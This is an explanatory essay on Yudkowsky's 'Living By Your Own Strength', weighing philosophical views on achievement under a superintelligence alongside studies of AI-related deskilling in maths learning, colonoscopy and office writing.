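# Living By Your Own Strength: would an all-providing superintelligence hollow out human achievement?

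## What does the essay argue?

"Living By Your Own Strength" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence. He published it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 22 December 2008. It argues that people lose something real when they live by tools that they neither understand nor could make. For example, a hunter-gatherer who wants music in the evening whittles a flute and plays it. A person today opens an app on a phone, and could build neither the app nor the phone. With a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, the same person could ask for a symphony and get a better one than any human ever composed. The music improves each time, but the listener contributes less to it. Yudkowsky thinks a good future could reverse this loss.

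Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He and Robin Hanson were the main contributors to the blog Overcoming Bias from its launch in November 2006. According to the EA Forum, he founded LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, in March 2009, using his old posts as its first content. Many of those posts belong to "sequences", series meant to be read in order. This essay is from the sequence on Fun Theory, his name for the study of what would make life worth living once present-day problems are solved.

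### Why anyone needed a theory of fun

The starting point was a complaint about utopias. George Orwell observed that the Christian Heaven, as writers usually portray it, "would attract nobody", in a passage that LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page quotes at length. Yudkowsky treated this as a practical problem, because if nobody can picture a future they would want to live in, people may lose the motivation to work for one. He also noted that conservatives use the prospect of endless boredom as a knockdown argument against longer lifespans, and sometimes against progress itself. Fun Theory was his answer to them. It also had a theological use, since a list of what a benevolent designer would provide can be used to judge the present world, which he thought plainly failed the test. He called his goal eutopia, a good future that people would want to live in, as opposed to a utopia that only sounds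 perfect.

Yudkowsky wrote the series quickly. It opened on 17 December 2008, and LessWrong's archive dates "High Challenge", "Complex Novelty" and "Sensual Experience" to the three days before this essay. "High Challenge" is the most closely related of the three. A reader commenting on it quoted its picture of where technological progress might end, with people staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". In that essay, Yudkowsky proposed replacing low-quality drudgery with better challenges. "Living By Your Own Strength" adds that it is not enough for life to contain difficult things if somebody else's machinery deals with them.

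### The argument

Two short versions of the argument exist. *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength* reproduces a summary from the LessWrong wiki for a group re-reading the old posts. Yudkowsky wrote the other in January 2009, when he condensed the whole series into *31 Laws of Fun*, advice for anyone trying to imagine a better world. The tenth and eleventh laws come from this essay.

The essay begins with the claim that hunter-gatherers made their own bows, baskets and flutes. This is broadly right. *The cultural evolution of technology*, a scholarly account of how foragers spread over the globe, lists spears, bows, flaked stone tools, clothing, fire-making gear, pottery and boats among the things they relied on. Foragers could make their tools, which is what Yudkowsky's argument needs, but they may not have known why the tools worked. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex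 about the book *The Secret of Our Success*, quotes a traditional recipe for an arrow. A right-handed archer must use feathers from the left wing of a bird, preferably an upland goose, and lash them on with sinew from the back of a guanaco, a relative of the llama. Whoever wrote down the recipe repeatedly asks about the reasons for these steps, such as whether chicken feathers would do and whether the choice of wing matters. An archer could follow every step correctly without knowing the answers.

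The modern half of the contrast is also factual, and nobody will dispute that we use many tools we don't understand and couldn't make. Yudkowsky then claims that this is part of our alienation from our "design environment", the conditions in which human minds evolved. That claim is psychological and much harder to establish. Diet, group size, working hours and nearly everything else changed too, so if modern people do feel estranged from their surroundings, unfamiliar tools are only one of many possible causes. Yudkowsky is right to say only "part of", and we don't know how large that part is.

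The second psychological claim is that it is much less fun, in the summary's words, "to read something in a book than to discover it for yourself." Anyone who has solved one puzzle and had another spoiled will recognise the feeling. But the comparison makes discovery look a little better than it is, because it assumes the attempt succeeds. Most attempts at discovery fail, and a reader can cover in a week what took a century to discover.

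Yudkowsky concedes that specialization is critical to our present civilization. He is not telling people to give up everything they can't make themselves, since a world that lived that way would be far poorer and could feed far fewer people.

The essay concludes that the future need not continue the trend towards relying on external things that we understand less and less. People now stay alive efficiently by specializing, but with a surplus of power, meaning more capacity than survival requires, they could treat life as a way to acquire new strengths. The essay predicts that such a surplus might exist, but its claim that people ought to use it this way is a value judgement that doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Someone could accept every fact about bows and phones, and most of the psychology, and still prefer to use the surplus for leisure.

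The missing premise is Law 11, in which Yudkowsky writes that living in eutopia "should make people stronger, not weaker, over time" and that its inhabitants should strike us as more formidable than we are. If so, life there can't consist only of lying in hammocks. He does not argue for the law in the *31 Laws*, which deliberately leave out the background theory. Whether strength is worth having for itself, or only because using it is enjoyable, is a question for the philosophers who write about achievement.

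AI does not appear in the wiki's summary of the argument or in the two laws. The closest thing is a remark in Law 10 that futuristic utopias tend to offer "more and more neat buttons" that do less and less comprehensible things for you, and such buttons need not be intelligent. The idea of a machine that provides everything comes mainly from elsewhere in the series. "Amputation of Destiny", which LessWrong's archive places a week later, is the source of Law 14, a warning that vastly superior beings rob humans of their role as main characters. "Free to Optimize", from the first days of January 2009, discusses how much a powerful intelligence should arrange people's lives. LessWrong's page on Fun Theory also mentions the common fear that no challenge will remain if superhuman machines meet our every need. Reading "Living By Your Own Strength" as an essay about superintelligence therefore extends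 its argument. The extension is natural because a superintelligence that grants requests would be the extreme case of a neat button. But even if the extension fails, the claim about bows and phones could still be right.

### Where the idea came from

Yudkowsky had distrusted borrowed ability for some time. In his 2007 essay "Truly Part of You", he proposed testing whether you really know something by imagining that the fact was deleted from your mind and asking whether you would work it out again. A pupil who can prove the formula for the sides of a right triangle would do so when they next needed it. A pupil who had only memorized it would not, so by this test their knowledge is borrowed.

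"Living By Your Own Strength" extends this idea from facts to tools. A person's own strength is what they can do with their own mind and body, or with tools they understand how to build. If every flute and phone vanished, a whittler could make a new flute within days, but nearly all phone owners would have to wait for someone else to make new phones.

The claim about books goes back to "Joy in Discovery", from earlier in 2008. Its lesson, that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out for themselves does not always help them, became Law 20 in *31 Laws of Fun*. Unlike bread, which is just as nourishing when someone else bakes it, the answer to a riddle loses some of its value when someone tells it to you, and you can't forget it and start again.

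The essay also draws on an older debate about farming. In a 1987 article titled *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race*, the scientist Jared Diamond argued that adopting agriculture was a catastrophe from which humanity has never recovered. His argument was largely about health. Early farmers, he said, ate a few starchy crops while foragers ate a varied diet, starved when a crop failed, and lived in crowded settlements where parasites and infections spread.

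Yudkowsky twice discussed on mailing lists whether agriculture was a mistake. In *Was agriculture a mistake?* (2002), he treated the question lightly. He said agriculture had been worth it for him personally because he liked knowing things, and that he expected life to go badly anyway until the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence remakes the world. His reply of May 2003, *The mistake of agriculture*, is closer to the later essay. In it he added standing armies and a ruling class to Diamond's list of harms, along with the psychological harm of moving from work that humans are adapted to, and presumably found fulfilling or at least tolerable, to labour that drains them. He thought being able to read the *Feynman Lectures*, a celebrated physics course, was worth this, but he allowed that others might disagree and called the dilemma temporary.

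That last remark makes the same point as the conclusion of "Living By Your Own Strength", that people now must choose between knowledge and satisfying work, and that a richer future could offer both. But his example, the *Feynman Lectures*, is awkward for him because the book teaches physics that other people discovered. The chance to learn it reconciled Yudkowsky to ten thousand years of drudgery, yet such learning is exactly the kind of borrowed strength he later valued less.

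Diamond's evidence supports the essay less than the similarity between the two arguments suggests. Bad teeth and epidemics don't show whether people suffer from using tools they can't make, and an early farmer could presumably weave a basket as well as any forager. If people lost their own strength in Yudkowsky's sense, they lost most of it long after farming began. Life before farming wasn't idyllic either. *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, a commentary on Diamond that Equitable Growth published, doubts that the age of hunting and gathering had any less murder, rape or enslavement of women than the age of farming. Yudkowsky can grant all of this, because he wants only one feature of that life back.

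### What readers objected

Three objections appear in the comments under *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, and all three are worth answering.

One reader pointed out that our ancestors already divided labour among men, women, children and slaves, so it is doubtful that they lived by their own strength at all. The historical point is fair, though the division was looser than people once assumed: in some foraging groups women hunt with bows, and in others men gather plants. The best reply is to drop the claim that each individual was self-sufficient. A man who never wove a basket had watched his aunt weave hundreds, and could have learned from her in a season. Any member of the band who cared to learn could have made any of its tools, which is mostly not true of us. This reply preserves the contrast with modern life but weakens it, because it claims only that our ancestors could have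 learned to make their own tools, and plenty of modern people could learn to make a good deal if they tried.

The same reader doubted the psychology. Some people enjoy neither discovering things nor reading about them, and some find both awful. Clever people forget this because they mostly meet each other. Yudkowsky has a partial answer in Law 10, which covers bodies as well as brains. Strength can mean dancing, carpentry or a long swim, and a person who is bored in libraries may be happy in a workshop. But some people will want none of it, and making self-improvement compulsory would break Yudkowsky's own Law 2, under which designers of a utopia shouldn't fill it with things they think people should do that aren't actually fun. I would put the essay's claim more precisely by saying that many people would enjoy growing stronger, and a good future should leave them room to do so.

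The remaining objection is about specialization. Another reader asked whether you would rather make all your own tools and never get round to what you really want to learn, or buy tools from someone who makes them perfectly and concentrate on your life. The reader added that a team of specialists solves a criminal case faster than a lone detective, and that nobody can absorb new strengths without limit.

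Yudkowsky has already conceded much of this. He grants that specialists are faster, and that speed matters while time is short and murderers are at large. His proposal applies to a world with power to spare, where people can learn to make a tool without using hours they need for living. Part of the objection still holds in that world. A violinist who buys her violin has chosen which strength to cultivate, and ten years spent learning to make violins would be ten years away from playing. Even people with very long lives would have to choose what to do first. The reader's question is therefore a strong objection to the idea that people should make their own tools, but it hardly affects Law 11, since the violinist who buys her instrument still grows stronger every year.

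### A flute, a bicycle and a computer

Law 10's phrase "tools they understand how to build" could mean several things, and which ordinary objects qualify depends on the reading. The table assumes an adult of average ability who is willing to spend some months learning.

| Tool | Make it from raw materials | Put it together from bought parts | Explain how the parts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden flute | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the finer acoustics |
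| Bicycle | No: the chain, tyres and bearings need industry | Yes | Yes, though its balance is surprisingly hard to explain |
| Computer | No | Yes, in an afternoon | In outline only |

Requiring people to make things from raw materials is too strict, because it rules out the bicycle and the steel knife that most whittlers would use on the flute. Requiring only that they can assemble the thing is too lax, because assembling a desktop computer is easier than building a good bicycle wheel and teaches you almost nothing about what happens inside the processor. Requiring that they can explain how it works comes nearest to what Yudkowsky seems to want, but it would have disqualified the archer with his goose feathers, who is supposed to be the model case.

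The deletion test from "Truly Part of You" works better than any of these. Suppose the tool vanished, but workshops, materials and other people's trades remained. Could you bring it back? The flute-maker could, and so could a keen cyclist after a year or so in a frame-builder's shop. For the computer, the answer depends on how capable a machine you want. Hobbyists build slow ones out of separate transistors and understand every wire, but no single person could design and manufacture a modern processor.

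Read this way, "living by your own strength" is a matter of degree, and how well a tool fits the phrase depends on who is using it and how long they have had to learn. That makes the phrase a poor rule for deciding what to ban from eutopia, but it can still be used to compare two futures by asking in which one people move closer to understanding what they use. A superintelligence could hand out devices that nobody could rebuild after a lifetime of study, and these would fit the phrase least for everyone alive. Law 11 adds that this shouldn't have to be permanent. If people do grow more formidable over time, they might be able to build a device that baffled them a century earlier.

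## Why should it matter who does the work if the result is the same?

If a superintelligence would give you a device for free, why take a century to learn to build it yourself? Yudkowsky wanted people to grow stronger, but he didn't explain in his laws what the strength would be for. Most effort is a means to an end. People cook because they want dinner, and exercise because they want to be healthy. If a superintelligence provided dinner and health on request, those reasons would disappear.

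In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits retold Aesop's fable of the grasshopper who plays all summer and the ant who works, and he took the grasshopper's side. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the "Lusory Attitude"* (2026), he defined prudence as giving up something good, such as leisure, only when that is necessary to get something better, such as survival, while trying to make such sacrifices as rare as possible. On his view, prudence would succeed completely only when nobody needed it any more. A superintelligence that could deliver any result would bring that about. If people would still have lost something, the loss must come from no longer doing the work themselves.

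Suppose that Asha, Ben and Carla all reach the summit of Everest and see the same view. Asha climbs, and has no other way up. Ben takes a helicopter. Carla climbs by Asha's route, although a helicopter at base camp would fly her up for free whenever she liked.

### Nozick's machines

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a tank in which electrodes would give you any experience you wanted. While floating in it, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, and he gave three reasons. We want to actually write the novel or make the friend, not just feel as if we had. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is no sort of person at all. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

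None of this counts against Ben, who really is on Everest. A superintelligence that grants wishes would also produce real dinners and real cures, so the experience machine is the wrong comparison for it. Nozick went on to imagine two machines that are closer to it, a transformation machine, which would turn you into whatever sort of person you wished to be, and a result machine, which would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all three machines, and suggested that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality. He dropped the subject there, without giving an argument about the result machine, which most resembles a superintelligence.

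If Ben wanted to climb Everest, he hasn't got what he wanted, but if he only wanted the view, then judging by the 1974 passage he has little to regret. In 1989 Nozick went further, writing that connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that the kinds worth having include exploring and altering the world. That would count against Ben even if he never cared about climbing, though Nozick didn't say how much. Nozick also wanted people's choices to be real and free, which if anything favours Carla, since she was the only one of the two climbers who had another way up.

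### Difficulty and competence

In *Achievement*, a summary of her book of the same name, Gwen Bradford (2016) goes beyond Nozick's hint and defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product can be worthless in itself. Being on top of a mountain has no value, she writes, yet the first ascent of Everest was a great achievement. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement rules out flukes. As the philosopher John Danaher points out on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), winning the lottery is exceptionally hard, but the winner has exercised no skill. Bradford doesn't require that success was likely, however. She still credits the people who developed penicillin, even though its development involved a good deal of luck.

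Bradford uses the helicopter example herself, and says that reaching the summit in one is hardly an achievement. Asha and Carla did equally difficult things equally well, so by Bradford's definition both achieved something, and the parked helicopter doesn't change that. Carla may even have achieved slightly more, if she had to keep resisting the temptation to use it.

Bradford argues that difficulty is good, even though people spend so much effort avoiding it. She relies on a form of perfectionism, the theory that a good human life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. Philosophers usually count reason among these capacities. Bradford adds the will, which we use most when things are hard, and her whole case for difficulty depends on that addition. Someone who regards willpower as a tool for getting through unpleasant necessities will not see why using it is good once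 those necessities are gone.

Bradford also considers the objection that washing clothes with a washboard is difficult, so it ought to be an achievement, but surely nobody has a reason to do it. She replies that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and that what we choose to do in our leisure time shows what we think is worth doing for its own sake. Mostly, she says, we should skip the washboard because more valuable achievements are available. That reply would also work in a world with a superintelligence, because string quartets and mountains would still be available.

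Bradford's theory doesn't fully fit Yudkowsky's hopes. First, it doesn't require people to understand their tools, so a climber in factory-made boots loses no credit. Second, it treats difficulty as relative to the person, so tasks stop counting as achievements once people grow strong enough to find them easy. Bradford says learning to drive is an achievement, for example, but an ordinary day's driving isn't. People who became more formidable every year would therefore need harder challenges every year to keep achieving things.

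### Choosing the harder way

Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A game has a goal that you could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball there. And the player accepts those rules because they make the game possible. In *Games and the Good*, a two-part paper by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka illustrates this last condition with a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer isn't playing a game, because he would gladly give up his inefficient method.

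Mountaineering passes all three tests. Hurka wrote in the New Statesman (2019) that a climber "would refuse a helicopter ride". Carla has refused one. We don't know whether Asha would have. She might have gladly accepted, which would make her more like the farmer.

Hurka thinks good games are valuable partly because they are difficult, and he gives a simple model of why difficulty is valuable. Each goal you achieve, other than by luck, is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal you achieved as a means to it. Suppose Asha must establish a high camp and be fit enough to climb from it. To establish the camp, she must cross an icefall and carry up tents, and to be fit enough, she must train at home and acclimatize on the mountain.

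| Attempt | Smallest goals | Intermediate goals | Summit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha or Carla reaches the top | 4 × 1 | 2 × 3 | 7 | 17 |
| A storm turns her back just below it | 4 × 1 | 2 × 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben books a helicopter and flies | 1 × 1 | none | 2 | 3 |

Hurka calls the model artificial, and its totals are easy to inflate. If Ben needed permits from a dozen offices, his total would rise sharply. Hurka can partly fix this by giving little credit for similar, repetitive subgoals. A harder problem is that the model measures complexity, while much of what makes Everest hard is cold, thin air and exhaustion. Hurka admits that he isn't sure what purely physical difficulty contributes. Bradford's account avoids this problem because exhaustion tests the will.

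Hurka also finds value in the player's attitude. If difficulty is good, then loving it for its own sake is good too, just as it is good to take pleasure in someone else's happiness. Carla loves the difficulty for its own sake and Asha may not, so on Hurka's view the climb with a helicopter waiting could be the better of the two. This is encouraging for anyone who expects to live alongside a superintelligence.

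Tasioulas disagrees, arguing in his half of the paper that play, not achievement, is the primary good in games. If he is right, a climber who grimly ticks Everest off a list has missed the main good of the climb, however hard she worked. Michael Ridge, in *Games and the Good Life*, objects to both views, partly because he thinks both men misdescribe play.

The example changes if there is an injured man on the summit. Asha's climb might now save his life, but Ben's flight would save it sooner. If Carla insisted on walking while the helicopter sat idle, nobody would admire her, and if the helicopter fetched him first, she could still have her climb but would rescue no one. Hurka accepts this consequence. He thinks that an activity is better in itself when it succeeds in producing something good, and that this is why we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. If a button could cure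 any disease, people could still go through the steps of medicine as a game, but they would not be curing anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Suits's utopia excludes that good because it is perfect, although Hurka allows that the utopia may still be better on balance, as it surely would be for the injured man.

### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, assumes that the development of superintelligence has gone well and examines a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains the book's central distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work and people fill their days with hobbies, art and conversation, while under deep redundancy the hobbies lose their point as well. Bostrom regards shallow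 redundancy as a fairly superficial problem, which a better culture of leisure could solve.

Much of what we call leisure has a hidden practical purpose, as Arena Magazine notes in its review. People go to the gym partly to be fit, but tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept. People study partly to know things, but a superintelligence could edit the knowledge into their brains. Even raising children is at risk. In a passage that Anthony Cuthbertson quotes in *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom suggests that if an AI made a perfect substitute parent, you might slightly harm your child whenever you did the parenting yourself.

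Learning would probably be the last work people still had to do themselves. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom told Johnathan Bi that a machine for downloading skills would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and rewrite them without damaging the owner's memories or personality. He said this would take mature superintelligence, and that until then the best way to learn is still to read, think and talk.

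In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom described what would still be worth having or doing. He started with pleasure, which he suspects may be the most important single thing, and the contemplation of beauty and truth. He then added activities worth doing for their own sake, and artificial purposes, which work like golf in that you adopt a goal and make it part of the goal that you may use only certain means. These cover Carla's climb. Other people can provide a purpose that you did not simply make up. If you care about a friend, and your friend wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. Wedding speeches and many traditions are like this. He also expects that "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, would become easier to notice, like stars after sunset, once urgent problems no longer obscured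 them.

The argument from other people's wishes is sound for wedding speeches, but people can also create such wishes artificially. In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save from sadness. He rightly finds this gimmicky, since the first person could simply not make the pledge. Hammerton objects more broadly that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might make up for a loss of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, so readers can't tell whether the exchange is a good one.

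Bostrom's world is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who hoped that people would use surplus power to grow stronger. Strength is a result too, and a superintelligence could deliver it overnight. Someone who woke up with a physicist's understanding would have it in her own mind, and if the edit went deep enough, she could rederive a deleted formula, which was Yudkowsky's test of real knowledge. If strength is all that matters, he has no reason to object to people being given it this way. To object, he needs something like Bradford's view that the effort of acquiring it is good.

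He could also accept the gift and care about what people do next. A woman with a downloaded talent for climbing still has to climb, and if she picks a mountain that is hard even for her, she achieves something. The two men are closer here than they first appear, since Law 11 is about a trajectory and Bostrom, in a line Cuthbertson quotes, thinks we should ask about the best trajectory rather than the best state. Nozick gives both some support, having observed in 1989 that most of us would prefer a life of rising happiness to one of falling happiness, even if the total were the same.

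### Masochism, pleasure and scarcity

A critic can say that it is perverse to insist on doing the work yourself. If you could get the knowledge just by asking, years of study would be masochism, and a problem that a superintelligence had deliberately left unsolved for you would be make-believe.

To call Carla a masochist is to confuse pain with difficulty. A masochist wants the pain. Carla may well accept warmer gloves and a cure for altitude headaches, but she will turn down a lift over the last thousand metres. She wants to do the climb, and the suffering is mostly a nuisance that comes with it. Some climbers say the suffering is part of the point, and the charge may be fair to them.

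The charge of make-believe is the stronger half of the objection, and whether it succeeds depends on the goal. A game of chess is real chess even though the pieces are wooden and nothing depends on the outcome. But someone who wants to be the first to discover a theorem, or to relieve suffering that would otherwise continue, wants a fact about the world that a superintelligence can't stage for them. If it leaves some suffering in place so that they can relieve it, they are helping to clear up something it allowed for their benefit. Hurka said a perfect world must exclude these goods, and designing better games can't restore them.

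Another objection is that pleasure, love and beauty are enough for a good life. Richard Kraut (2024) argues that intellectual exploration, loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment make a life go well because they are experiences. He sees no value in virtue without conscious thoughts or feelings. Bostrom's optimism rests partly on similar goods. According to Hammerton, Bostrom suggests that a person might have a meaningful life simply by loving and appreciating what is good, without producing any of it.

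Much of this is right, and the philosophers of achievement concede it. Bradford says that difficulty is not the most important value, and Hurka rejects Suits's claim that games are the supreme good. Making an evening with friends harder to get to doesn't improve it. So even if a superintelligence made achievement impossible, life would still have value. But if only experience counts, it is hard to say what Carla has that Ben would lack if he were given a vivid false memory of having climbed. He would have the same sense of accomplishment, yet most people would think he had been cheated. Love raises the same problem. Bostrom told Bi that even if a robot replaced a parent and nobody noticed, something might be lost, because the relationship was with a particular person.

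The remaining objection is that people admire toil because they have always needed it. A village that starved when the harvest failed had good reason to praise hard workers, and its descendants kept praising them after tractors reduced the need for their labor. Suits would agree about work. His Grasshopper, in a speech that The Marginalian quotes, says the only argument against his way of life is the contingent fact that people currently die if they don't work.

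This is a good explanation of why people feel guilty about resting. It explains less well why they admire climbing Everest and playing chess, which don't provide food, though perhaps these display abilities that once helped people get it. Bradford's evidence from hobbies doesn't settle the matter, because scarcity shaped hobbyists' minds too. But the same history shaped our taste for friendship and sweet food, and few people conclude that these are no longer good. Knowing where an attitude came from should make us check whether it is still justified. When we do, praise for drudgery looks much harder to defend than praise for skill.

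### Danaher's utopia of games

Danaher accepts that work is bad and proposes a utopia without it. His 2019 book argues that we should hasten human obsolescence in the workplace, according to *Automation and Utopia is now available*, an announcement from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He thinks that automation elsewhere in life is a threat, because it undermines achievement, distracts and manipulates people, and makes the world harder to understand. He considers two remedies. In a Cyborg Utopia, people would remain capable by merging with their machines. This option is closer to Yudkowsky's hope that people grow stronger, but Danaher doubts that it is practical or desirable, and according to the Dublin Review of Books he objects that it would still demand a life of work. He prefers a Virtual Utopia, in which people withdraw from work into games.

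His case for this draws on Suits and Hurka. In another IEET post he argues that a life of games allows a different kind of flourishing from the traditional one, and in his chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* he claims that such a life can satisfy our demands for meaning and purpose. A sceptical review in the Dublin Review of Books reports that his idea of the "virtual" doesn't require a headset or any other particular technology, and that it has room for craft skills.

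Suits imagined a world where mind-reading machines build you a house as soon as you think of one, and held that games would sustain people there forever. The philosopher Christopher Yorke replies by asking which games could do this, in a criticism Danaher discusses on Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Immortal players would get bored of games like ours, and if the games are unlike ours, nobody knows what they are, so it makes little sense to aim for them. This is a serious problem for Suits, but Danaher can mostly avoid it. He doesn't want people to live indefinitely, so chess, football and carpentry need only hold their interest for a lifetime.

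Alexander's worry about sport applies sooner. In his *Book Review*, he asks whether weightlifting would still be a sport if a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift in two years. It would be a duller sport to watch, but a lifter who knows she will lift 150 kilograms in two years still has to do the training. By Bradford's definition she would still achieve something, since a process can be difficult even when its outcome is certain.

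Other critics think Danaher gives up too much. An article excerpted by Ethical Psychology proposes a humanistic alternative based on various kinds of social work and quieter ways of relating to meaningful things. That would preserve some of the good that Hurka says games lack, as long as people still need one another. In Bostrom's world, however, people would need a social worker only if they specifically wanted a human in that role, as they might want a friend to give a wedding speech.

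Suits described a character who builds houses by carpentry, even though he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Danaher could call this a game, and Yudkowsky could call it living by your own strength. The carpenter has real skill and builds a real house, but nobody would have gone without shelter if he hadn't built it.

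## Do people lose skill and satisfaction when machines do things for them?

Suits's carpenter keeps up his craft without needing to, but real people might lose the skill, stop enjoying the work, or see no point in it once a machine did it better. One of these can happen without the others, though people often voice them as a single worry. A chess master who loses every game to a computer may be playing better than ever, and a driver who has forgotten how to read a map may not miss it.

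### Maths practice with a chatbot

Some of the best evidence on skill comes from a randomized trial at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part over four 90-minute maths sessions, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, others with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest on their own. Afterwards they took a test on the same topic.

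The broadcaster KQED reported that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those who worked alone, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems than those who worked alone and matched their test scores.

So hints prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice produced no extra learning. It also misled the students. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high achievers who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

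The trial covers a few topics at one school, and it shows students failing to acquire a skill, while deskilling also includes losing skills people already have. The chatbot was a 2023 model that made mistakes. A better one might teach more, though its answers would also be more tempting to copy. The education think tank FutureEd cites the trial and a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that learning requires.

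### Doctors who got used to help

The best-known study of people losing a skill they already had is about doctors who search the bowel for growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The clinics used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

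In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The confidence interval for that six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who come to rely on help are less motivated and focused without it.

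But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

The results on days with AI are also odd. An earlier randomized trial found that this device raises detection by about a fifth. That increase would have taken these doctors from 28.4%, their unaided rate a few months before, to roughly 34%, but they reached only 25.3%. Deskilling could explain this if the doctors had grown careless on AI days too. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain it at least as well, although the drop on days without AI persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

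Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Polish figures below count patients with adenomas and the Norwegian figures count patients with polyps of at least 5 mm, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

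| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 veterans | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before the AI. The margins of error are narrow enough that a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely. But the less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

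Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper gives a possible explanation for their different results. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If the effect fades once the help stops, the Polish doctors may have become less watchful rather than less skilled. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, which an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called "a reassuring signal". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

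Together, the studies suggest that machine help is riskier for learners who let it do the exercise for them than for experts who already have the skill. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's hope that people will keep growing stronger, because to do so they must repeatedly become learners.

### Boredom after the chatbot

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did everyday office writing, such as a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did a different one alone, while others had no AI for either.

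ChatGPT improved the work it helped with, but according to Dataconomy the improvement didn't carry over to the next task, and some people then did slightly worse than those who had never used it. People who went from using ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) and a 20% rise in boredom (Fortune, 2025). They also felt more in control.

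Yudkowsky would presumably expect control and enjoyment to rise together when people go back to using their own strength. In these experiments, they moved in opposite directions. One explanation is contrast, as when someone who has just ridden an electric bicycle notices every hill on an ordinary one. That effect may wear off by the next morning, but we can't tell from the experiments because they measured how people felt right after each task. The tasks were also chores, such as writing performance reviews, which few people do for pleasure. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a violinist would enjoy her practice less after hearing a machine play.

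An older result suggests the opposite. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely asked people to assemble plain IKEA storage boxes and then bid real money for them. Builders bid an average of 78 cents, while people who had received the same box ready-made bid 48 cents. Amateurs who folded origami frogs and cranes valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued an expert's, although outsiders thought the amateurs' work nearly worthless. The extra value depended on finishing the job, since people whom the researchers stopped before the last steps bid much less for their boxes.

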